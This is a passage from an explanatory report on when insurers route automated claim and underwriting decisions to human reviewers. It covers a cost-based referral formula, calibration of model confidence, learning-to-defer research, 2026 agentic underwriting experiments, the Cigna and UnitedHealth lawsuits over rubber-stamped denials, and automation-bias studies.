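| Referring a customer for suspected fraud | Human validation | The customer faces delay and suspicion and can't answer a score they don't know about |
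| Refusing life cover or charging more because of health | Human validation | The harm can last for years, and the applicant rarely sees the data behind the decision |

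## How cases are routed to a person

Once an insurer has decided which kinds of decision need a person, it uses a routing rule to determine whether software completes each case alone or sends it to a reviewer. The rule needs several steps because some reasons for involving a person come from the law, some from the size of the claim, and others from doubts about the file.

### Five checks, in order

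A routing rule starts from the outcome that software proposes, such as "pay €640" or "refuse", and applies these checks:

1. Legal exclusions. If the law reserves the proposed outcome for a person, the case goes to one, regardless of the amount or the model's confidence.
2. Limits on amount and case type. Claims above a set sum go to a handler, as do certain kinds of claim, such as those involving an injury.
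3. Missing or conflicting data. The case goes to a person if a necessary fact is absent or two documents disagree about it.
4. The model's uncertainty. The case goes to a person if the estimated chance of a wrong outcome is too high.
5. Random selection. A small share of the remaining cases goes to a person although nothing seems wrong with them.

Suppose the insurer of the flooded kitchen lets software pay claims up to €1,000. The €4,300 payment exceeds that limit, so a handler sees it. A neighbour downstairs claims €640 for a soaked carpet, and the software proposes to pay in full. No law requires a person to approve that outcome, and the amount is below the limit. But if the neighbour's form gives 8 May as the date of the damage and the carpet fitter's report gives 3 May, the claim goes to a handler because the dates conflict. If the dates agree and the model's confidence score is high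 enough, the software pays, unless the claim is among the one in fifty that the insurer selects at random for a handler to review.

Legal exclusions come first because the law bars software from making those decisions at any level of confidence. The missing-data check comes before the uncertainty check because a model can report high confidence on a bad file. The software that read the plumber's 8 as a 3 might well have reported 99% confidence in the 3, but a comparison with the date on the claim form would have exposed the problem. Random selection comes last because the insurer needs to sample only the cases that the other checks let through.

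The proposed outcome can change while a case is being processed. If the neighbour sends a new invoice and the software now proposes to pay €640 of €900, the case includes a partial refusal, and the rule has to run again from the start. Otherwise an insurer could clear a harmless payment and then change it to an adverse decision that no person sees.

### When review is worth its cost

The law leaves many cases open, and for those somebody has to choose how much uncertainty is too much. The choice depends on six quantities:

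- p, the chance that the machine's outcome is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong outcome stands
- c, the cost of a review
- h, the chance that the reviewer misses an error
- r, the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct outcome
- M, the loss from spoiling it

Without review, the average loss per case is pL. With review, someone pays c every time. The reviewer misses some errors, which leaves an average loss of phL, and spoils some correct outcomes, which adds (1 − p)rM. Review therefore pays when pL is greater than c + phL + (1 − p)rM. Subtracting phL from both sides gives

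p(1 − h)L > c + (1 − p)rM

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the cost of review, including the damage reviewers do. Solving for p shows that a case should go to a person when p exceeds (c + rM) / ((1 − h)L + rM).

In an invented example, a review costs €25, and reviewers miss 30% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct outcomes, at a loss of €400 each. The numerator is then 25 + 0.02 × 400 = €33. For a payment where a mistake costs €400, the denominator is 0.7 × 400 + 8 = €288, so the threshold is 33/288, or about 11.5%. For a refusal where a mistake costs the customer €8,000, the denominator is 0.7 × 8,000 + 8 = €5,608, so the threshold falls to about 0.6%.

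With these numbers, it makes sense to let software make payments without review even if one in ten is wrong, but to let it refuse claims without review only if more than 99.4% of its refusals are right. An insurer would also struggle to show that its software was this accurate. It would need to check about 500 refusals and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.6%. This is a practical reason to have a person review every refusal, even where no law requires it.

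Using the same M for payments and refusals is a simplification. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a refusal makes the insurer pay money it didn't owe, while one who wrongly overturns a payment denies a customer a valid claim. If the second mistake costs €2,000 rather than €400, the threshold for payments rises to about 20%, so sending correct payments to reviewers isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

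If reviewers miss 90% of errors instead of 30%, the threshold for refusals rises from 0.6% to about 4%. Fewer refusals are then worth paying to review, but the insurer would usually do better to improve the reviews than to cut them. If 3% of refusals are wrong, reducing the share of missed errors from 30% to 10% saves 0.2 × 0.03 × €8,000 = €48 per refusal, nearly twice the cost of the original review.

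*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes a similar comparison of the cost of review, the loss if the software's output stands, and the loss that remains after a person has reviewed it. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of actual reviewers, but it lists what an organisation should measure, including the share of known machine errors that reviewers accept (h) and the share of correct outputs that they change (r). An insurer can estimate both by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work.

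### Does this put a price on rights?

One objection to the formula is that the €25 cost of a review doesn't reduce a customer's right to fair treatment. The order of the checks partly addresses this, because the formula applies only to cases that have passed the legal exclusions. A health insurer in California therefore can't use it to argue that a clinician's review of a medical refusal is too expensive. A customer's right to contest an automated decision afterwards also doesn't depend on p.

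*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* also has an organisation first set limits, such as a maximum rate of serious errors, and then look for the lowest-cost threshold that meets them. If no threshold does, the system doesn't qualify for autonomous processing, and the organisation may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Insurers also put a value on errors even if they never write down a number. Suppose an insurer lets software refuse claims alone with an error rate of 2%. With the invented costs above, leaving out review makes sense only if a wrongful refusal does less than about €2,350 of harm. By leaving it out, the insurer accepts that valuation, which a supervisor can challenge more easily if it is written down.

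The objection is stronger when it concerns whose losses count. If L includes only the insurer's own money, the insurer gains from a wrongful refusal that nobody contests, and would never review refusals if it followed the formula. L must also include the customer's losses, which the insurer has an obvious reason to underestimate. A supervisor examining a routing rule should therefore first check how the insurer estimated L.

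An average error rate can also hide unfair treatment of particular groups. A model might be wrong on 0.4% of refusals overall, below the 0.6% threshold, but on 3% of refusals where the applicant's doctor writes by hand. If the insurer uses the average, those applicants get no review, even though their error rate is above the threshold. The insurer should estimate p separately for groups like this and set a maximum error rate for each, even if doing so costs more than the formula justifies.

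### Where the estimate of p comes from

In practice, p usually comes from a confidence score attached to each output. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, the software should be right on about 900 of 1,000 claims with a score of 90%. To test this, an insurer groups past cases by score, using only cases whose correct outcome it knows, and counts the errors in each group. If the software is right on only 800 of those 1,000 claims, the real p is 20%, not 10%. An insurer that trusted the score would pay these claims automatically, even though their real p is above the 11.5% threshold for review.

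A calibrated score can still be useless for routing. If software is right on 90% of claims and gives every claim a score of 90%, the score is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find the 10% that are wrong. A useful score must also be lower for wrong outcomes than for correct ones.

Both properties matter in an experiment by Alves and Vermeersch (2026), reported in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. A small language model answered questions, mostly about short passages of text, and the paper compared several ways of scoring its answers. The model's stated confidence looked well calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 percentage points between score and accuracy. But the model used only eight different values across 10,705 answers. A cut-off of 50% let through almost every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were correct, barely more than the 80%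 that were correct without a filter.

Alves and Vermeersch also trained a small add-on that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. Its scores were worse calibrated, with an average gap of 22 points, but much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the same 50% cut-off, 95% of the accepted answers were correct, and they included 76% of all correct answers. Rescaling can fix poor calibration afterwards, but it can't fix a score that puts cases in the wrong order, because it leaves the order unchanged. The experiment used a single small model, and the add-on worked less well on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, so an insurer would have to train and test such a score on its own documents.

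#### Why a language model's stated confidence needs testing

A language model generates a confidence figure such as "95%" in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ties the figure to how often the model is wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, meaning one whose plan was fixed in advance, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Routing cases by these figures therefore tends to let difficult cases through without review and send simple ones to reviewers.

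Choosing a more accurate model doesn't reliably solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, though it tended to give higher chances to the problems it did solve. Insurance files are much easier than open conjectures, so the size of that error doesn't carry over. But the result fits the broader pattern that a model's ranking of cases can be useful even when its percentages are wrong.

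Some systems instead ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. This catches random errors but misses errors the model makes every time. If the wording of a doctor's report leads a model to attribute the father's heart attack to the applicant, it may do so in all five attempts, and the unanimous answer will look reliable. A check against a separate source, such as the applicant's own questionnaire, is more likely to catch this error.

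### The share automated and the errors let through

A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but sends more cases to people. The size of this trade-off depends on the quality of the score. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), software either used its own answer or sent the case to a person. When 95% of the automated cases had to be correct, it could automate almost no cases using the language model's raw score, but 42% using a calibrated score that combined other evidence. With the calibrated score, it could automate 57.5% when the requirement was 90%.

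Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, found an even larger difference when software read fields from invoices and order forms. The researchers work at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, but used public datasets. They allowed an error rate of at most 10% among the fields that skipped review. Under that limit, the models' own confidence signals let 0.1% to 7.0% of fields skip review. The researchers then built a score from whether the text was legible, whether the value appeared where that field normally does, and whether it passed fixed checks and matched a second model's reading. This score let 49% to 72% of fields skip review under the same limit.

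A 10% error rate per field would still be far too high for many insurance documents. If errors were independent, only about 1.5% of medical reports with 40 entries would be free of mistakes. An insurer has to set its target for the final decision first and use it to calculate the error limit for each field, with stricter limits for entries that can lead to a refusal.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for reading claims files that by default filters out extractions with a confidence below 0.7. This threshold can be a reasonable starting point for research data, but it doesn't account for how serious an error would be. An insurer that kept this default for claims decisions would apply the same standard to a misread phone number and a misread diagnosis. The paper recommends regularly auditing the extracted data against expert-checked samples,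 which would show how many errors pass the threshold.

### Learning to defer

Confidence thresholds account only for the machine's weaknesses. The idea is old, and *READY or Not* (2026) credits Chow with the best rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Learning to defer, a more recent approach, also models the reviewer's errors and sends a case to a person only if that person is likely to do better than the machine.

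Suppose software is right on 60% of claims involving a rare kind of roof damage, and ordinary handlers are right on 58%. A confidence threshold would send these claims to handlers, who would spend time on them without improving the results. Now suppose software is right on 94% of claims with faded invoices, and handlers are right on 99%. The software's confidence seems fairly high on these claims, but a handler would remove most of the remaining errors. Under learning to defer, the insurer would send the faded-invoice claims to handlers and look for a specialist to review the roof claims. The formula's h and r now vary from case to case instead of being averages.

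*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that most work on learning to defer involves one model and one human, and that the rule for deferring is learned from past cases and recorded expert decisions. Insurers have plenty of recorded decisions but often don't know which were right. A wrongful refusal that a family never contested appears in the data as correct, so a system trained on these records could overestimate how accurately handlers refuse claims. The insurer would need independent experts to decide a sample of old cases again. Even if the data showed that software refuses claims more accurately than staff, the legal exclusions would still apply.

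### When there are more referrals than reviewers

If a routing rule refers 120 cases a day and the staff can review 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 30 working days it reaches 600 cases, and a new referral waits six days before anyone opens it. The formula has so far left out the harm this delay causes customers.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for software that shares its work with a limited number of experts. The software should refer a case when the expected cost of a machine error exceeds the cost of review plus the cost of the extra waiting that the referral causes for others. As the queue grows, the machine's answer has to be more doubtful to justify a referral. In the invented example, adding €40 for waiting raises the referral threshold for payments from 11.5% to about 25%, and for refusals from 0.6% to about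 1.3%. A busy insurer would therefore mostly stop reviewing moderately doubtful payments but keep reviewing nearly all refusals.

In the mathematical model of Saketos and colleagues, software has to answer alone once the queue is full. An insurer can't allow that when the law reserves a refusal for a person. It has to let those cases wait, find more reviewers, or pay the undisputed part of the claim in the meantime. It should also write down in advance how thresholds may change with the backlog and which may never change, so that a manager facing 600 open files can't raise the threshold until the queue disappears.

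A long queue can also make reviews worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as changing with the amount of work already done, and sets lower and upper limits on workload. If tiredness raised the share of missed errors from 30% to 60%, a team that reviewed twice as many cases would need more hours but catch only slightly more errors.

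Saketos and colleagues also show why the rule should include random selection. When software completes a case alone, nobody learns whether it was right. If it happens to do well on the first few water damage claims, it may stop referring them, and nobody would find out if those early results were misleading. The algorithm Saketos and colleagues developed avoids this by assuming that accuracy is low until enough reviews show otherwise. An insurer can get similar protection by continuing to send some apparently safe cases to people. The researchers assumed that experts are always right and tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions, so their figures don't describe claims handlers.

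### Three underwriting experiments from 2026

Researchers have begun to test parts of this sequence on commercial underwriting. The three experiments below cover finding doubtful recommendations, recognising missing information, and enforcing fixed exclusions.

#### A second agent that criticises the first

In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) had one AI agent draft a recommendation to accept, decline or refer an applicant. A second agent then checked the draft for unsupported facts, contradictions and breaches of the underwriting guidelines, and the first agent revised it once. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The design sends every case to a human underwriter, who makes the binding decision.

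The researchers compared this system, the same agent without a critic, and manual underwriting on 500 cases, of which 100 were simple, 250 medium and 150 complex. The critic raised the share of correct recommendations from 92% to 96% and cut the share of cases with invented facts from 11.3% to 3.8%. The agent would have wrongly accepted 18 risky applicants without the critic and five with it. Most of the benefit came from complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%, compared with a rise from 98% to 99% on simple cases.

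The critic was especially good at finding conflicts between documents. One restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent alone recommended standard terms, while the critic flagged the contradiction. In a separate test with 30 deliberately inconsistent files, the agent alone flagged 13 and the version with a critic flagged 27. The critic raised at least one issue in 45% of the 500 main cases, so an insurer that sent every flagged file to a person would still have many files to review.

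Manual underwriting scored 100% only because the underwriters' decisions were the answer key, so the experiment can't show whether the system is better or worse than people. It also measured the quality of recommendations but didn't test whether underwriters would notice the 4% that were wrong.

The cases weren't real applications either. Roy and Singh describe them as curated and expert-validated, and they treat their results as upper bounds on what an insurer would see in production. The data came from the company Snorkel AI, whose *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes an underwriting dataset with a simulated insurer and thousands of fictional companies that insurance professionals checked for realism. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be a related benchmark, in which GPT-4.1 both invented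 3,000 companies and played the human underwriter. The researchers found that success fell by up to 20% when a model had to solve the same task correctly several times. Roy and Singh ran each of their 500 cases only once, which can make a system look more dependable than it is.

#### Recognising that a fact is missing

Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested software that could accept or reject small businesses' applications on its own or refer them to a person. They used a language model to write a 143-page underwriting guidebook covering 127 types of business. They created five applications for each type, 635 in total, and people checked the expected answers. Some applications clearly broke a rule. Others required a calculation, such as the share of a shop's floor area used for groceries. In a fifth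 of the cases, the deciding fact was unavailable, and the intended answer was to refer the application to a person.

The simplest system was a single language model with fixed extracts from the guidebook. A second retrieved relevant passages for each application. The third, a group of agents, could also look for missing facts in simulated outside data, check multi-step rules and refer cases that it couldn't resolve. With GPT-5.2, the share of correct decisions was as follows:

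| Type of application | Single model | With retrieval | Agents with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several steps of reasoning | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact, not available | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All 635 applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

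The agents improved most on the applications that nobody could decide from the available information, but they still got 20 of these 127 wrong. Finding the right passage in the guidebook didn't help with these applications, because the software also had to detect that a fact was missing. An insurer could catch some of them with a fixed rule that refers any file with an empty required field to a person. The agents were also slightly worse than the single model at spotting open violations, which fixed rules can also do once the facts are in the file.

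Changing the procedure improved accuracy more than upgrading the model did. Replacing the cheaper GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.2 raised the agents' overall accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 85.1% to 86.5%. With GPT-5.2, using the agents instead of the single model raised overall accuracy by 8.9 points. Part of that gain came from the agents' ability to search the simulated outside data for missing facts, which the single model could not do.

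The 86.5% may not apply to a real insurer, because each type of application made up a fifth of the test, while a real insurer may receive mostly straightforward ones. If 80% of applications met all the rules and each other type made up 5%, the same results on each type would give about 96.6% for the agents and 92.1% for the single model, shrinking the gap by half. The final answer key contained 127 acceptances, which equals the number of applications that plainly met the rules. The harder types therefore seem to have included no applications that deserved acceptance, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often software would turn away a good applicant with a complicated file.

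Richardson and colleagues think the right boundary between automatic decisions and referrals depends on the relative costs of wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, unnecessary reviews and delay, and they don't claim to have found it. These costs are largely the quantities in the formula above.

#### Fixed rules between the agents

Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, built the exclusions into the routing between agents. Agents first read the application and assess the risk. Ordinary program code then checks fixed limits, such as whether a driver has two or more major violations in three years. An application that breaks a limit goes to a person and never reaches the agent that sets the price. The system also refers cases to a person when a combined confidence score falls below 0.80.

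The researchers compared their system with a single prompt to a large model and with a chain of agents that checked compliance only at the end. They used 20 invented applications, and one expert supplied the correct answers. Their system correctly handled all six applications that broke a fixed limit, while the single prompt got five right. In the one it missed, it quoted a courier company a premium of $5,200 although the main driver had three serious violations, including drunk driving. The chain of agents also caught all six but got every other case wrong.

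Over all 20 cases, however, the new system got 70% right and the single prompt 75%, a difference of one case. The new system did worse on cases that required weighing a warning or recognising uncertainty. Of the four cases meant to test referral for low confidence, it got only two right. It was also much slower, averaging 269 seconds per application against about six for the single prompt, mainly because it ran several of its agents on a small local computer to keep sensitive data in-house.

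The perfect result on fixed limits is plausible for program code, but the code depends on a language model to extract the number of violations from the application. Six cases are too few to show how often that extraction fails. A system that failed on 39% of such applications would still get all six right about one time in twenty. The tools standing in for official driving records and credit checks returned random data, so the experiment also can't show how well the system would work with real sources.

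Each experiment compares different designs on the same cases, which can be informative even when the cases are synthetic. The results support using separate checks for fixed exclusions and missing facts instead of relying on a general confidence score for either. An insurer can't get its own p from these results, because real files contain bad scans, unusual businesses and applicants who leave things out on purpose. None of the three experiments measured how often underwriters miss a machine's error or change a correct recommendation to a wrong one, so an insurer would have to test its own reviewers to find h and r.

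## What a reviewer does, and why review often fails

A routing rule only sends a case to a human reviewer. Whether the customer benefits depends on what the reviewer does next, and insurers publish very little about that.

Suppose software recommends refusing the family's whole €5,200 kitchen claim. The reasons shown on the reviewer's screen are that the damage is consistent with long-term damp and that an exclusion applies. She can click "confirm" without checking them, but to validate the refusal she has to look at the evidence and read the exclusion. The photographs show dark, soft wood on one cabinet but fresh swelling everywhere else, and according to the plumber's report, a joint split on 8 May. The exclusion applies to damp that has built up over months, so it fits only the one cabinet. She changes the refusal to a payment of €4,300 and writes down why.

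Suppose this took her 12 minutes: three for the report, four for the photographs, two for the policy and three for the reasons. She needed the original evidence because a summary would have repeated the software's mistake, as one did for the underwriter who never saw page 9 of the medical report. She needed the policy wording because the exclusion was narrower than the recommendation implied. She also had to know what old rot looks like and be able to change the result. If any one of these had been missing, she would probably have confirmed the refusal, and the file would still show that a person had reviewed it.

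### The Supplement's three tests

Version 7.0 of the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, the NAIC's optional questions for state examiners, contains three tests for human review. In Legal 500's summary, the tests are whether the reviewer has real authority, whether she is qualified, and whether the insurer can show that the process works.

Authority means being able to reverse, modify or escalate a decision. A handler can formally have this authority and still rarely use it, so examiners should also consider whether overrides happen and whether the insurer documents them. If she can confirm a refusal with one click but needs a form and a manager's signature to overturn it, she will learn to object only in the worst cases. Escalation also requires somewhere to send the case. Hilton reports that Eric Ellsworth, the consumer representative at the NAIC, has called for a "well-defined exception handling"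 process for cases a model can't deal with.

According to Legal 500, the reviewer should have the experience and qualifications to evaluate the AI tool's performance, which takes more than knowledge of insurance. A loss adjuster with 30 years' experience can recognise rot but may not know that the model tends to mistake shadows for mould, while a data scientist may know about that error but not how to recognise rot. The insurer can easily teach its adjusters about the tool's known errors by giving them a short list with examples.

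An insurer could pass the first two tests with an organisation chart and some CVs. The third is harder because the insurer has to show, with measures such as override and escalation rates, that its review process supports effective oversight. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) similarly advises insurers to have evidence of how their controls operate in practice.

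Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes a process that would fail, in which software at a large health plan produces thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex ones, check the others for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a timestamp. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the problem, and gives no figures on how common the practice is. But two American lawsuits allege similar practices at named insurers.

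### Cigna: 300,000 refusals in two months

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the codes didn't match, a doctor signed the refusal, and could sign many at once. According to internal records the reporters reviewed, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

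At an average of 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours in total. Doctors may have given some files proper attention, since an average doesn't show how closely they looked at any particular one. But for every file that got 12 minutes, about 600 others would have needed to get no time at all to keep the average that low.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple way to check codes for common, low-cost procedures, that it doesn't use AI, and that it runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters less than Cigna's reply suggests, because a fixed rule that compares two codes can correctly detect a mismatch that exists only because a receptionist entered the wrong diagnosis. Cigna's point about timing is stronger, although patients may be billed for a test they have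 already had.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, accusing its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients had pleaded no facts showing an unlawful scheme (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

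On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he found three of the six named patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. But he let some of the others pursue claims for unfair competition and breach of the fiduciary duty to act in the interest of a plan's members. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes the decision to let these claims proceed to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

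A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, and two remain, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Both sides asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to file their arguments for a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a parallel class action over PxDx in Connecticut and a California trial date of 30 November 2027. No court had yet decided whether the doctors' signatures counted as a review.

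### UnitedHealth: staying within 1% of a prediction

The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is more about who makes the decision than how quickly it is made. The tool predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage patients sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

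The lawsuit followed an investigation by the health news outlet STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. An employee could still say that a patient needed one more day, but would miss the target by a wide margin. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, employees would have more room for judgement about each one, but to meet it they would have to offset a longer stay for one patient with a shorter stay for another.

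UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs the tool, called it a guide that helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

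The judge let two claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke a promise. The Cigna case also relies partly on the insurer's own requirements. An insurer that assures customers a person will decide their claims may create a duty that no statute imposes.

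The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers evidence that can reveal whether reviewers were free to disagree. UnitedHealth argued that some of the families' requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The court left that question for later and ordered the company to produce documents on how the tool works, its oversight by an internal AI Review Board, and whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make recommendations on this care. It doesn't have to disclose the source code or the data, but the pay records are probably more useful than the code for judging the review.

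The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool. This fits the families' account, but a comparison over time can't separate the tool's effect from that of changes in targets or training that came with it.

The case hasn't reached a decision on the facts either. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September 2026 to submit expert statements supporting a class action. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), in August they were also opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the rule that customers generally can't challenge prices filed with a regulator.

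### What successful appeals can't show

The families' original complaint says that patients or their doctors win more than 90% of appeals against these denials, and calls this the tool's error rate. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 reversals are almost no evidence of how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

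People who appeal aren't a random sample. They are more likely to have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a relative with time to make phone calls. They may also submit a document the insurer didn't have, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. But the people least able to appeal are often the sickest, and nobody corrects the wrong denials they accept. The reversal rate could therefore overstate or understate the true error rate.

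Medicare Advantage as a whole has the same problem on a larger scale. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients or providers appealed 11.7% of denials and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.6% of all denials, at least in part, while 88.3% were never appealed.

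Finding the error rate requires a random sample of all denials. The inspector general of the US health department took such a sample for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). Experts re-examined 250 requests that large insurers had denied in one week of June 2019 and estimated that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but the two studies cover different years and use different standards, and neither looks separately at denials that involved software.

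### The same override rate, with 80 or 1,080 wrong refusals

Insurers can count overrides without waiting for appeals, which may be why the Supplement mentions them. But an override rate combines how often the software is wrong with how often reviewers notice. Imagine two insurers whose software each proposes 10,000 refusals, with a person reviewing every one:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
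| Proposed refusals that are wrong | 2%, or 200 | 12%, or 1,200 |
| Share of those that reviewers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Override rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 80 | 1,080 |

An examiner who sees only the 1.2% override rate can't distinguish A from B, although B wrongly refuses more than 13 times as many customers. In the table, every override is also assumed to be justified. A reviewer at A who overturned 120 refusals at random would report the same 1.2% but catch only two or three of the 200 errors.

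A rising override rate is just as ambiguous, since the software may have got worse or the reviewers may have got better. A falling rate may mean that a new model is more accurate, but it could also mean that the reviewers have stopped reading the cases.

To tell A from B, someone has to re-examine refusals that reviewers have already confirmed. If independent experts decide 500 of these again, they should find about four wrong refusals at A and about 55 at B. At 12 minutes each, this takes 100 hours. The 10,000 original reviews, if done properly at the same pace, take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time employee works in a year. At 1.2 seconds each, one person could finish them in three hours and 20 minutes. If an insurer reports 10,000 reviews but only a tenth of the staff time they would need, an examiner can learn more from those two figures than from the insurer's override rate.

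### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are, so they can directly measure the share that people catch. They have mostly tested doctors and volunteers, rarely claims handlers. The closest comparison to a medical director or an adjuster is a professional who looks at evidence along with a machine's suggestion.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, although they could examine the images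 themselves.

Training in AI may not prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a preprint, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received the ordinary advice and scored 85% on average. The other received advice to which the researchers had added errors in three cases, and scored 73%. After adjustments, the difference was 14 percentage points.

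*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) found little benefit in showing reviewers the model's reasons. The study tested 457 clinicians with written cases. A deliberately biased model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 73%. When the model also showed which parts of an X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance.

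However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They may not have checked either well. The result suggests that part of the problem is how people treat advice from any source. If so, a manager who signs a junior handler's refusals needs much the same safeguards as one who signs an algorithm's.

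An insurer can't use any of these numbers as its own h, the term in the earlier cost formula for the share of errors that reviewers miss. Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching, and they have no backlog or target. Errors are also much more common in experiments than they should be at work. A reviewer at Insurer A who handles 40 cases a day sees fewer than one wrong refusal a day. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If something similar happens with claims, reviewers will be least attentive when the software is good, and the experiments may overstate how well they catch errors.

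### People with AI against the better of the two

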